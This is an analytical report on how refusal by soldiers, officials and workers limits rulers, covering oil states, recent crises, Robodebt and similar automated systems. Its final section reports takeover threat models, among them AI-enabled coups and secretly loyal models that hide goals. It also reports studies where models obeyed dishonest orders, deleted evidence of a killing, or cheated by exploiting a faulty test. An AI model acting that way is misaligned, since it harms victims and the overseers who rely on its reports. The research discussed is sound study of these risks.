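In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross examined 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He suggested three reasons. Governments with oil can keep taxes low and spend generously, so people have less reason to demand a say. They can also pay for larger security forces. Finally, an economy that grows through oil may not move people into the kinds of work that make them harder for a government to ignore.

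Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons between countries are misleading. Saudi Arabia, for example, might have been a monarchy even without oil, since it was already one before oil was found there. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), they followed countries over long periods, in some cases from before they produced oil, to test whether countries became less democratic as they grew more dependent on it. They found no such effect, and some of their results suggested a slight effect in the opposite direction.

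Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied to Haber and Menaldo in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that foreign companies kept much of the profit until governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s, so oil could hardly have made rulers independent before then. When they analysed the later period separately, they found that oil did make a transition to democracy less likely. Their argument is plausible because it is based on who received the money, but they chose to split the period after Haber and Menaldo had published, so the result is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

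A government that relies on oil also depends on the people who produce it. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the Shah, and output fell from about six million barrels a day to about 1.5 million. His government had needed little tax from ordinary Iranians, but it could not run for long without tens of thousands of oil workers. A ruler with oil therefore depends on fewer people and can try to keep them loyal by paying them well, recruiting foreigners or posting guards at the gates.

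### South Korea, Madagascar and Iran

Three recent crises show how differently things can turn out depending on what soldiers and officials do.

Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and accused the opposition, which controlled parliament, of anti-state activities. Soldiers and police went to the National Assembly. Citizens gathered outside and stood in front of military vehicles, while staff blocked the doors with furniture. Special forces broke windows to get in, but they did not shoot or storm the chamber, and nobody died. Less than three hours after the declaration, all 190 members present, out of 300, voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it before dawn.

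The special forces commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had telephoned and told him to break down the doors and drag the members out, and that he had not carried out the order. Yoon denied giving it. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to citizens' resistance and to the passive conduct of soldiers and police. Few of these men openly defected, but most worked slowly, which gave the members enough time to vote.

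In Madagascar, young people began protesting in September 2025 about power cuts and a lack of running water. According to Chenoweth and Cebul, the protests were peaceful at first and became more chaotic after police used tear gas and rubber bullets. The United Nations human rights office counted at least 22 deaths in the early days, some caused by looters and gangs, but the government disputed the figure. On 11 October, soldiers from the army unit CAPSAT announced that they would refuse orders to shoot and joined the crowds in the capital. President Andry Rajoelina fled the country. Parliament voted to impeach him on 14 October, and the same day a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. He became president three days later.

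The soldiers who brought down Rajoelina belonged to CAPSAT, the unit whose mutiny had helped him to power in 2009. The campaign may count as a success by NAVCO's rules, since protesters had demanded his resignation and got it within weeks. But the country's rulers now depended on CAPSAT more than ever. Chenoweth and Cebul thought it unclear whether the protesters would resist the new military government if it could restore water and electricity.

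The Iranian protests began on 28 December 2025, when merchants in Tehran closed their shops as the currency collapsed. They spread across the country and turned against the Islamic Republic itself. The government cut off the internet on 8 January 2026, and its forces killed very large numbers of protesters that night and the next. The streets were mostly quiet by mid-January. The government put the dead at 3,117. HRANA, a human rights group based in the United States, later documented about 7,000, and some estimates were several times higher. Nobody could make a reliable count because the internet was down and families were under pressure to keep quiet.

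No Iranian unit is known to have changed sides. The Revolutionary Guards, who helped suppress the protests, are separate from the regular army and control large businesses, so their commanders stood to lose their income, and perhaps their lives, if the government fell. Korean officers, by contrast, served a democracy whose courts could send them to prison for obeying an illegal order, and they could see that parliament was about to overrule the man who had given it. The Iranian merchants withheld something valuable, as their predecessors had in 1978, but this time oil workers did not stop production.

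Summy's account fits the three cases better than protest size or public anger does, if we add that the security forces themselves must have something to gain, or at least little to lose, from disobeying. Leipzig's officials also held back in 1989, when they could not expect clear orders from Berlin or help from Soviet tanks. Protest size cannot explain the results because Iran's protests were probably much larger than Madagascar's, and public anger cannot because it was surely greatest in the country where the government survived.

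### Exposed lies as a cause of revolt

Koreans saw an attack on parliament, the Malagasy had no water, and Iranians were watching their savings disappear. None of these three crises began with the exposure of a lie, but other recent protests did follow a revelation. Chenoweth and Cebul describe protests in the Philippines after a government report disclosed that corruption had consumed more than $2 billion meant for flood relief. Indonesians protested when they learned that members of parliament received a monthly housing allowance many times the minimum wage, though the allowance was unfair rather than a lie. In Serbia, protesters blamed corruption and negligence after a railway station roof collapsed and killed more than a dozen people.

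A revelation of this kind comes with other grievances. Filipinos who learned about the missing money had also lived through the floods, and they might have protested about the floods alone. Researchers can't separate these motives using NAVCO, because it records a campaign's goals, methods, size and outcome but not whether its members felt deceived. They could add that information from speeches and banners, but nearly every opposition calls the government a liar, so almost every campaign would be coded as one whose members felt deceived.

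A larger problem is that NAVCO includes only campaigns that happened. It can help show what distinguishes successful campaigns from failed ones, and the most likely factors are broad participation, workers who can disrupt the economy, and soldiers with a reason to disobey. But it omits cases where newspapers exposed a stolen election and no campaign followed. To find out how often deception leads to revolt, researchers would have to start from a list of exposed deceptions, such as elections that credible observers found to be falsified, and count how many led to revolt and how many did not.

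## Automated government systems that people refused or overturned

A government computer system that decides who gets a benefit, or who must pay one back, usually affects people one at a time, by letter, whereas a stolen election affects a whole country on the same day. Few of the people affected by such a system can tell whether their own case is a one-off mistake or part of a pattern. Systems of this kind went badly wrong in Australia, the Netherlands and England. Public inquiries later examined all three, and their findings can be used to trace who objected, who carried on and what finally stopped each system.

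### From the counter to the software

The American political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with the public and have real freedom in how they apply the rules. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers replaced such officials in two Dutch services, one of which awarded student grants. Officials there once judged each applicant personally. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. By the early 1980s, they did little more than press a button to accept the computer's decision. From 1986, staff typed in the students' forms and the computer decided without them. Students later began entering the data themselves.

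Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer who stopped a driver could give a warning instead of a fine, and a prosecutor or judge could reconsider the case if the driver didn't pay. After 1990, cameras and a central collection agency took over, and nobody with legal training looked at a fine unless the driver appealed. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a "screen-level bureaucracy" when its staff work through a computer that leaves them little choice, and a "system-level bureaucracy" when no official handles ordinary cases at all.

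Somebody still has to interpret the law, but now the system's designers do it. The designers of the student grant software, for example, coded a rule on travel expenses in a way that a court later rejected. Even so, Bovens and Zouridis thought automation had almost perfected the application of the law, because it rules out personal favouritism towards applicants.

Their account concerns legality and political control, but it also has consequences for refusal. An official at a counter who thinks a rule is unjust can quietly decide a case differently, and hundreds of officials doing this can weaken a policy. In a system-level bureaucracy, only the few people who design, run or supply the system can stop it by refusing to work. Staff who answer the telephone can still help a caller or leak a document, but they cannot stop the system from sending out its letters.

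### Robodebt

In 2015, the Australian government adopted a plan, which critics named Robodebt, to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. A Royal Commission, a powerful form of public inquiry, reported on it in 2023, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview. The government expected the package containing the plan to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

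By law, a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight. The tax office often had only the total an employer had paid her over a year. If that total did not match what she had declared and she did not explain the difference, the system divided it evenly across the fortnights and treated the result as her income.

A made-up example shows how this created false debts. A student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job and claims $500 a fortnight for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earns nothing. Under the rules, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit, and she loses 50 cents of benefit for every dollar above that. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 a fortnight. At that income she would have lost 0.5 × (1,000 − 100) = $450 of her benefit each fortnight, so the system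 calculates that she was overpaid by $5,850 over the 13 fortnights. Although she owes nothing, she receives a demand for $6,435, which includes the 10% penalty that Robodebt added to debts.

The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, had matched tax and welfare data for years, but staff used to investigate each case before demanding money. They reviewed about 20,000 files a year. From September 2016, the department sent 20,000 notifications a week. It deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to force people to reply online. Anyone who ignored a letter, or never received it, could get a debt based on averaged income. By late January 2017, this had happened to 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The department could take the money from their current benefits or tax refunds without their agreement.

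The first to object were lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014, they warned that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal that went to Cabinet the next March did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way income was assessed would not change. In 2017, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, asked about the 2014 advice. Officials falsely told him that a later change to the process had dealt with the lawyers' concern. He concluded that the debts raised by the system were accurate based on the available information, and ministers used his report to answer their critics.

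The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled officials of the other department in 2015, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four people it investigated, including Scott Morrison, who as a minister had approved developing the proposal, before becoming prime minister.

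Some staff also objected. The Canberra Times reports that Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, warned that the government was "stealing" from vulnerable people, and retired in mid-2017 after nobody acted on her warnings. Others stayed, although *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions claiming that frontline staff and their bosses knew the debt recovery was illegal. *Lawyers scared of department boss, Robodebt royal commission told* (Johnson, 2023) reports evidence that lawyers held back adverse advice for months because they were too frightened to give it to the head of the department.

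The tax office had more power to stop the scheme than any of these people, because averaging was impossible without its data. *Tax office raised robodebt data concerns* (InDaily, 2022) reports that Tyson Fawcett, a director at the tax office, emailed the department in 2017 asking it to "cease and desist" using the data until it could give assurances about how it was doing so. The department kept using the data, and one director's email did not amount to a decision by the tax office to stop supplying it.

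People who received the letters had to account for earnings from as long as five years earlier, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. Some paid money they did not owe because they could not disprove the debt. Others appealed to a tribunal, which ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department corrected those cases but kept averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its decisions at this level, so other people were unlikely to hear about them.

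Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato took the government to the Federal Court in 2019. In Masterton's case, the department recalculated her debt as zero in the hope of ending the case before a judge could rule on income averaging. It also asked the Solicitor-General for advice, and in September he told the government that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government conceded Amato's case and announced on 19 November that it would stop raising debts on averaging alone. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people.

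Voters had less to do with ending Robodebt. Labor promised a Royal Commission before the 2022 election and set one up after winning. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government let independent experts examine the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions, publish important tribunal rulings on benefits, and improve how managers respond to frontline staff. All of these would make it easier for people to find out that the same error has affected others.

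### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare and checks afterwards whether they were entitled to it. NL Times' *Parents faced 'unprecedented injustice' for years in childcare subsidy scandal* (2020) explains that from 2012, officials treated parents as fraudsters if they had filled in a document incorrectly or paid too little of their own share of the cost. Officials also regarded dual nationality as suspicious, and stopped parents' allowances without giving reasons. The authority claimed to be fighting fraud, which had become a political priority after reports in 2013 that Bulgarian gangs were abusing Dutch benefits.

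The authority read the law as all or nothing. If a parent received €12,000 and had to contribute €1,000 herself, but could prove that she had paid only €900, the authority could demand the whole €12,000 back. It often labelled such parents' conduct as deliberate or grossly negligent, and then refused to let them pay in affordable instalments.

Software mattered less in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal than in Australia's Robodebt. From 2013, a model scored applications for risk, partly by whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials checked those with the highest scores without being able to see what had raised them, but they still made the decisions. In one notorious case, a fraud team needed no algorithm to cut off benefits for hundreds of parents who used the same childminding agency. Dutch officials had much of the freedom that Australian officials lost under Robodebt, and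 few used it to refuse. Automation therefore can't be the main reason the injustice lasted so long.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran that agency, began challenging the authority in 2014. The Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* describes a book on how she used internal documents to expose the scandal. Inside the authority, the legal adviser Sandra Palmen wrote in March 2017 that it had wronged the parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on her memo. The national ombudsman criticised the authority that summer. But the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading until October 2019, so parents who kept paying were realistic about their chances. Michiel van Nispen, who chaired a second parliamentary inquiry, said in 2024 that all three branches of government had been "blind", according to the Dutch House of Representatives'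 *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*.

Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws, and the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, did most to force the government to act. They kept asking for documents that the authority was reluctant to release. When it gave some parents their files in December 2019, it had blacked out page after page. The responsible junior minister resigned that month. A year later, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020) concluded that the authority had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. According to the Associated Press, the inquiry found that "an administrative error without malicious intent" could trigger a fraud investigation.

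The whole Dutch cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. Its response to the inquiry, *Kamerbrief met reactie kabinet op rapport 'Ongekend onrecht'* (2021), set out a flat-rate payment of €30,000 for the victims. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party again won the most seats at the election two months later, so parliament did far more than voters to hold the government to account.

### The A-level grades of 2020

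English students take A-levels at about 18, and universities use the grades to decide whom to admit. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the government cancelled the exams. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would have achieved and to rank the students in each subject.

Ofqual expected teachers to grade generously, so it used a statistical model to keep results in line with earlier years. Teachers' grades would indeed have raised the share of entries earning an A or A* from about a quarter in 2019 to well over a third. For each grade in a subject, the share of a school's students who received it was roughly C + r(q − p). Here C is the share of the school's students who had achieved that grade in the subject over the previous three years, q is the share predicted from the earlier exam results of the students being graded, p is the share predicted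 in the same way for the past students, and r is the fraction of the students being graded who had such results.

Suppose 5% of a school's history students had earned an A*, q is 8%, p is 6% and r is 0.9. The school gets 5% + 0.9 × 2%, or 6.8%, which is two students in a class of 30. The two students the teacher ranked highest get an A*, and the third cannot, however good she is. The model could produce a sensible total for the country and still be unfair to her. In very small classes, where the statistics were too unreliable to use, Ofqual relied on the teachers' grades. This helped private schools, which teach more small classes, and their share of top grades rose more than twice as much as state comprehensives' share did.

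Ofqual concealed much less than the Australian and Dutch authorities. It consulted the public on its general approach but published the full technical details only on results day. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help in the spring but objected to the confidentiality agreement Ofqual wanted the society's experts to sign. In July, the House of Commons Education Committee warned that the system could be unfair to disadvantaged students.

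Teachers could have stopped the model by refusing to rank their students, but that would have left the students without grades. McGuinness saw the same difficulty in strikes by people who care for others. Teachers also did not yet know what the results would be, so they had little reason to refuse.

Students received their grades on Thursday 13 August, and the model had lowered 39% of the teachers' grades. Students protested outside the Department for Education, and lawyers prepared legal challenges for some of them. The government had already promised that students could appeal using their mock exam results. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on Saturday and suspended them within hours. On Monday 17 August, Ofqual and the government announced that students would receive the grades their teachers had given them, unless the model's grade was higher. Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, told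 the Education Committee in September that the basic mistake had been to believe that the public would ever accept such a system.

### Why the students won in four days

| System | How people learned of the decision | How long it lasted | What mainly ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Letters sent over several years | Just over three years from full launch | Court cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Demands sent over several years | About seven years | A lawyer, journalists and members of parliament |
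| A-level grades | Results for everyone on one morning | Four days | Protest and political pressure |

The students opened their results at the same time, compared them with friends, and in many cases soon learned what their teachers had recommended. By midday the problem was common knowledge among them. Someone with a Robodebt letter usually could not work out how the department had calculated the debt, and might have been too ashamed to mention it to a neighbour. Dutch parents whom the tax authority called fraudsters had even more reason to keep quiet.

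Visibility cannot be the whole explanation. By January 2017, Australian newspapers and social media were full of stories about false debts, and campaigners had set up a website to collect them, but Robodebt lasted almost three more years. The government wanted the savings and could present its critics as defending people who cheated the taxpayer. The British government, by contrast, had a ready alternative that cost it little money, and it had to decide quickly because universities were filling their places. The students had parents in every constituency, and many complained to members of the governing party. The Scottish government had dropped a similar system two days before the English results, which made it harder to argue that nothing could be done. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most.

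In each of the three cases, people with little leverage reached somebody who had more, as in Galtung's chain of nonviolence. None of the systems fell because people withheld something the authority needed. In Australia, refusing to cooperate could even leave recipients worse off, since not responding led to a debt. So many recipients could not use the website that the department had to hire large numbers of temporary staff. This unintended cost helped to wipe out the expected savings, but the scheme continued. Students had nothing to withhold from Ofqual, so their protest worked through politicians who wanted their families' votes.

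The inquiries also offer little evidence that people stopped cooperating because they discovered a deception. Most of what officials had hidden from Cabinet and the Ombudsman became public only several years after Robodebt had ended. The lying prolonged the scheme because it misled the Ombudsman, who was supposed to check it. In the Netherlands, concealment gave journalists and members of parliament a second scandal to pursue, and probably made the government fall sooner. English students felt cheated, but their main complaint was that the method was unfair, and Ofqual had openly defended that method.

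### Withdrawals and survivals since 2025

Amsterdam tried to build a fairer system for detecting welfare fraud, called Slimme Check ("Smart Check"). During testing, its developers found that it was more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants, and the city dismantled it after a series of bias audits. No applicant had to refuse anything, because the city looked for the fault itself and published what it found. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems in democracies and autocracies, and Slimme Check was the only one that officials had formally dismantled.

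Britain repeated one of Robodebt's mistakes in 2025. HMRC, the tax authority, stopped child benefit for about 23,500 families after travel records suggested that they had left the country and not come back. Many had returned by a route the records missed. Some families in Northern Ireland, for instance, had flown home to Dublin and driven across the border. HMRC left families to prove that they still lived in the United Kingdom. The Detail, an investigative site in Belfast, and the Guardian reported the families' stories that autumn. Within weeks, HMRC apologised and said it would check its own employment records and give families time to reply before stopping payments, but it kept the data-matching.

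In the United States, Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates and lets police forces search one another's records. In August 2025, an audit by Illinois's secretary of state found that Flock had given federal border agents access to data from the state. The company had denied having federal contracts, and its chief executive admitted that some of its statements had been inaccurate. Evanston, a city near Chicago, switched off its cameras within days and gave notice to end its contract. Of these cases, this one best fits the causal claim about deception, because a customer caught a supplier in a false statement and withdrew its cooperation. But Evanston could end only its own participation, and its drivers still pass cameras in other towns. Sania and colleagues say Flock has cameras in more than 6,000 cities and argue that such a scattered network is hard to dismantle because nobody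 can decide for all its users.

Live facial recognition has survived much stronger opposition in Britain. Police park a van in a busy street, and its cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a list of suspects. Sania and colleagues found that 13 forces were using the vans, and that the officers operating them had wide discretion and no specific law to restrain them. In August 2025, the Equality and Human Rights Commission, the official equality regulator, said that the London police's policy on the technology broke human rights law. The government nevertheless announced in January 2026 that it would increase the number of vans from ten to fifty.

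Many people support the facial recognition vans because the police can point to arrests. Those who object have very little cooperation to withdraw, since the police scan faces without asking. To avoid the cameras, pedestrians have to notice the van in time and take another street. In 2019, a man in Romford, east London, covered his face as he walked past a van. Officers stopped him, photographed him anyway and, after he swore at them, fined him £90.

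## Whether AI could replace the officials, soldiers and workers who can refuse

Any of the police officers in Romford could have let the man with the covered face walk on. If a machine had done their work, nobody on the street could have made that choice. Hannah Arendt imagined robot soldiers that would free a ruler from needing anyone's support, and two works from 2025 argue that AI could free a whole government from that need. One describes somebody using AI to seize power, and the other describes governments gradually ceasing to need the people they govern, without anyone seizing power.

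### A coup that needs no soldiers

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, starts where Gene Sharp did. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers. The argument continues as follows:

1. Anyone who stages a coup today has to persuade soldiers to cooperate. In established democracies they rarely do, partly because they expect one another to stay loyal.
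2. AI will become better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, hacking and administration, and will control robots that can replace soldiers.
3. Armies and governments will adopt it, because they fear falling behind rivals that do.
4. Some of these systems will obey one person or a small group, whatever the law requires.
5. That person can then take power without persuading anybody. Strikes and civil disobedience may fail afterwards, because AI can do the strikers' work.

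Most of the dispute is likely to be about the fourth step. The simplest way it could happen is for leaders to openly demand obedience. A head of state is often the formal commander of the army, so he can argue that its robots should follow his orders. Suppose engineers train the robots to obey both the law and the president but don't specify which comes first. If a court and the president then disagree about what is legal, the robots might follow the president. Forethought expects strong pressure to make military AI obey the law, but thinks that a war or another emergency could override it.

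AI systems could also be secretly loyal to one person. The head of an AI company who had replaced his researchers with AI could order it to make the next generation of models serve him while appearing to serve their customers. Those models would build the same secret loyalty into their successors, and eventually an army would buy some of them. Researchers have already trained models that hide a goal until they can act on it. Forethought calls such deception basic and easy to discover, and thinks that at present somebody would almost certainly notice an attempt to build it into a prominent model.

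A few people might have much better AI than everyone else, since companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Those people could use it to design weapons without engineers who might alert the press, or to hack robots the army already owned. They would not need to control the whole army, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

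Forethought says all of this requires AI far beyond what existed in April 2025. Some of its figures also rest on generous assumptions. For example, its estimate that a company could run millions or billions of AI workers by 2030 assumes that each one computes as efficiently as a human brain.

### Governments that stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process in which nobody has to plan anything:

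1. Governments serve their people partly because people vote, and partly because governments need them to pay taxes, fight and run offices.
2. Companies and governments replace people with AI where it is cheaper or better, and those that hold back lose out to rivals.
3. Governments then need people less, so it costs them less to ignore people's wishes.
4. People cannot easily correct this through the economy or public opinion, because AI is weakening their influence there too.
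5. People may eventually have no real influence over the state, even if they still vote.

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that states built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and willing soldiers. It also draws on Margaret Levi's work on why governments rely on willing taxpayers. A government cannot do too much harm to the population from which it recruits its police, and an individual officer can refuse an order. Neither limit would apply to an automated force, which might also detect a protest before it grew. Laws drafted and interpreted by AI could become too complicated for citizens to use without AI's help.

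The fourth and least obvious step is that the government could stop depending on most people for revenue. Suppose AI puts them out of work and the government supports them by taxing AI companies. They would still have an income, but they would depend on the government for it.

*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) uses a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how quickly this revenue could shrink. In this formula, the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP is (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α)), where α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital and ε measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, an increase in α from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers the limit from 46% of GDP to 18%.

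Irwin and colleagues propose a tax on the use of AI models, which AI companies would pay and cloud companies would help check. The tax could replace the lost revenue but would not restore the taxpayers' leverage, because the government would rely on a few companies instead of millions of workers. Irwin and colleagues compare this future with oil states, where they say most citizens live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia, one of their examples. Its rulers spend heavily on their citizens, so a government that doesn't need people's money may still pay to keep them quiet.

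Both arguments combine things that have already happened with predictions.

| Premise | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Rulers need soldiers, officials and taxpayers | Observed, though some rulers need much of the population very little |
| Governments that need citizens less give them less say | Disputed, mainly on evidence from oil states |
| AI does some official work | Observed, for instance in choosing which tax returns to investigate |
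| AI obeys improper orders more readily than people do | Observed in some experiments, but not with every model |
| AI can do nearly all the work of armies, offices and companies | Forecast |
| Competition forces governments to use AI for that work | Forecast, though competition already encourages them to buy it |
| AI can hide a loyalty from expert auditors | Forecast; researchers have demonstrated only simple versions |

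### How often people and AI obey bad instructions

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared how human and AI agents responded to the same kinds of dishonest instruction. In the study, 390 Americans wrote instructions for an agent who would report ten die rolls for them, knowing that higher reports paid more. Another 975 people acted as agents and earned a bonus for following the instructions, which were also given to OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. People and machines almost always obeyed requests for honesty. When the instructions asked for as much cheating as possible, 42% of the people complied, compared with 93% for GPT-4 (Max Planck Institute for Human Development, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*).

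A tax game had similar results. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross. When the instructions asked agents to declare none of the income, 26% of the human agents complied, while GPT-4 complied 61% of the time. Many people still refused when the researchers swapped the instructions written for people with those written for machines, so differences in wording don't explain the gap.

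Three other models also cheated at dice when told to. Most of the cheating continued after a reminder that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, and stopped only when the instructions ended with an explicit ban on misreporting the rolls.

These experiments involved a few cents, but Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested whether 16 models would help cover up an apparent killing. He told each model to monitor staff messages at an invented bank, protect the bank's profits and obey its chief executive. In the messages, an employee found evidence of fraud, went to meet the chief executive in the basement, and then wrote that he was stuck there and bleeding. The chief executive hinted that he had killed the employee and asked the model to delete the employee's messages.

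Rivasseau ran the test ten times with each model, and the models deleted evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve models did so at least half the time, and the other four never did. One of those four, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the man in all ten runs. Another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had complied with 98% of the requests to cheat in the die-roll experiment. A model's willingness to cheat for pennies is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to a violent crime. However, Rivasseau used only one scenario, stressed obedience heavily and did not test any people, some of whom might also have deleted the messages.

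Status may also affect how readily AI obeys. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026) reports that AI agents complied with unsafe requests more often when the requester had higher status than they did. Some of the requests were trivial, such as telling a dirty joke, so this is weak evidence about military orders.

*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) came closer to the subject of coups. It tested how 24 American and Chinese models responded to requests for help with gaining or removing power. The models refused 3% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense, 15% of requests to reduce somebody else's power, and 24% of requests to take somebody else's power for oneself. In this last category, refusals rose from 14% when the loser was one person to 41% when it was a whole society.

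The models thus helped with most attempts to take power from a society, but the ideal refusal rate would not be 100%. The requests did not say how the user meant to gain power, and some could have been legitimate, such as an opposition party trying to win an election. Martorell and colleagues also tested only single answers, with the models' reasoning switched off.

A model's stated choices can differ greatly from its behavior. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the dishonest shortcut in all 200 written dilemmas. But it cheated in 103 of 120 runs on coding tasks that it could not complete honestly because a faulty test contradicted the instructions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs and reported the faulty test in 238 of them.

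Average refusal rates also don't show whether refusals happen independently or together. Suppose a plot needs ten officials who decide independently, and each has a 42% chance of going along. All ten would go along about once in 5,900 attempts. If ten copies of one model did these jobs, always made the same choice and complied 93% of the time, the plot would go ahead 93% of the time. This example exaggerates the difference, because officials influence each other and a plotter can choose the most willing ones. The same uniformity could also stop a plot, since a model that refused would refuse in all ten jobs.

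### Surveillance and protest in China

Some of the best evidence that AI helps governments control people comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman compared reports of more than 9,000 protests and other incidents with government purchasing records. They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest. They then tested whether the technology reduced protests by looking at the effect of good weather, which usually leads more people to protest. This effect was weaker in places that had already bought more of the technology. The companies that won the contracts then developed more software, including products for private customers.

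Cameras, unlike the weather, were not distributed at random, so the places that bought them may also have hired more police, or kept more protests out of the news reports that the researchers counted. Beraja and colleagues tried to allow for other differences between places, so their conclusion is plausible, but they could not observe the technology stopping a protest.

There is much less evidence that surveillance has let China manage with fewer police. The political scientist Xu Xu (2021) compared Chinese counties before and after they adopted an earlier digital surveillance system. After adopting it, county governments spent more on public security, arrested more activists and provided fewer public services. The cut in services supports the third step of the gradual disempowerment argument, since a government that can identify its opponents has less reason to please everyone else. But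 higher security spending usually means more security staff, who could refuse orders.

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues compared, collects data about residents of Xinjiang, a region in western China, and flags people for officials to investigate. People still have to visit homes, enter data and make arrests. Around the time the platform was introduced, the region advertised about 100,000 security jobs in a single year.

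People can stay in such a system without acting as a check on it. Sania and colleagues found that users often failed to follow the procedures meant to give humans oversight. Another of their six cases was Lavender, a system the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected militants. In 2024, intelligence officers told the magazine *+972* that they had spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike. The army said its analysts examined targets independently. If the officers' account is accurate, they could refuse to approve a strike but had almost no time to find a reason to do so.

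Repression can also make surveillance software less accurate, a problem the political scientist Eddie Yang calls the "digital dictator's dilemma". People who fear punishment hide their opinions. This preference falsification can mislead rulers, and it also means that AI trained on what people write has less information about what they think. In an experiment with Chinese data, Yang found that AI was worse at censorship where there had already been more censorship and repression. Data from freer countries reduced the problem.

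Propaganda may be easier to automate than policing. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with material based on real influence campaigns by authoritarian states, and most helped at least some of the time. A government that uses such models needs fewer writers who might leak their instructions.

### Who could still refuse

Automation rarely replaces everyone at once. Like oil workers, the few people who remain may have more leverage, but they are also easier for a ruler to watch and to pay well. Partial automation is a stronger objection to *Gradual Disempowerment*, which depends on AI replacing most human work, than to the coup Forethought describes, which might need only a small force of armed robots.

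A ruler would also depend on the technicians who built and maintained the AI systems, though Roger Berkowitz thought them less likely than soldiers to refuse. Forethought expects AI to replace many of the researchers who now develop it, but a ruler would still need some technicians unless AI became self-sufficient.

If the builders work for a private company, the ruler needs the company too. Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, argues that authoritarian states are as likely as democracies to lose control of the AI they build into their administration. He cites a Palantir executive who said in 2021 that the software company aimed to become "the US government's central operating system". Veitch offers legal theory rather than measurements, and he may underrate what an autocrat can do to a company's directors. Even so, a ruler who replaced a million officials with one supplier's software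 would depend on that supplier and find it hard to stop.

AI might also disobey its ruler. In 2026, developers reported that some of their AI agents had acted beyond what they had authorised. That should worry anyone planning a coup, but it gives the public little protection. Strikers can appeal to a soldier's conscience, and he may refuse to shoot because he thinks it is wrong. An AI system that departs from its orders by mistake, or to pursue some other goal, could do something worse than it was told to. Forethought acknowledges that somebody might use such a system to seize power in a coup and then lose that power to it.

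### AI designed to refuse

Some developers and lawyers want AI to refuse the orders that a conscientious official would refuse. In January 2026, Anthropic published a "constitution" describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. It observes that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and citizens, and that AI could remove this check by making that cooperation unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure of power requires, and to refuse to help, even if Anthropic asks.

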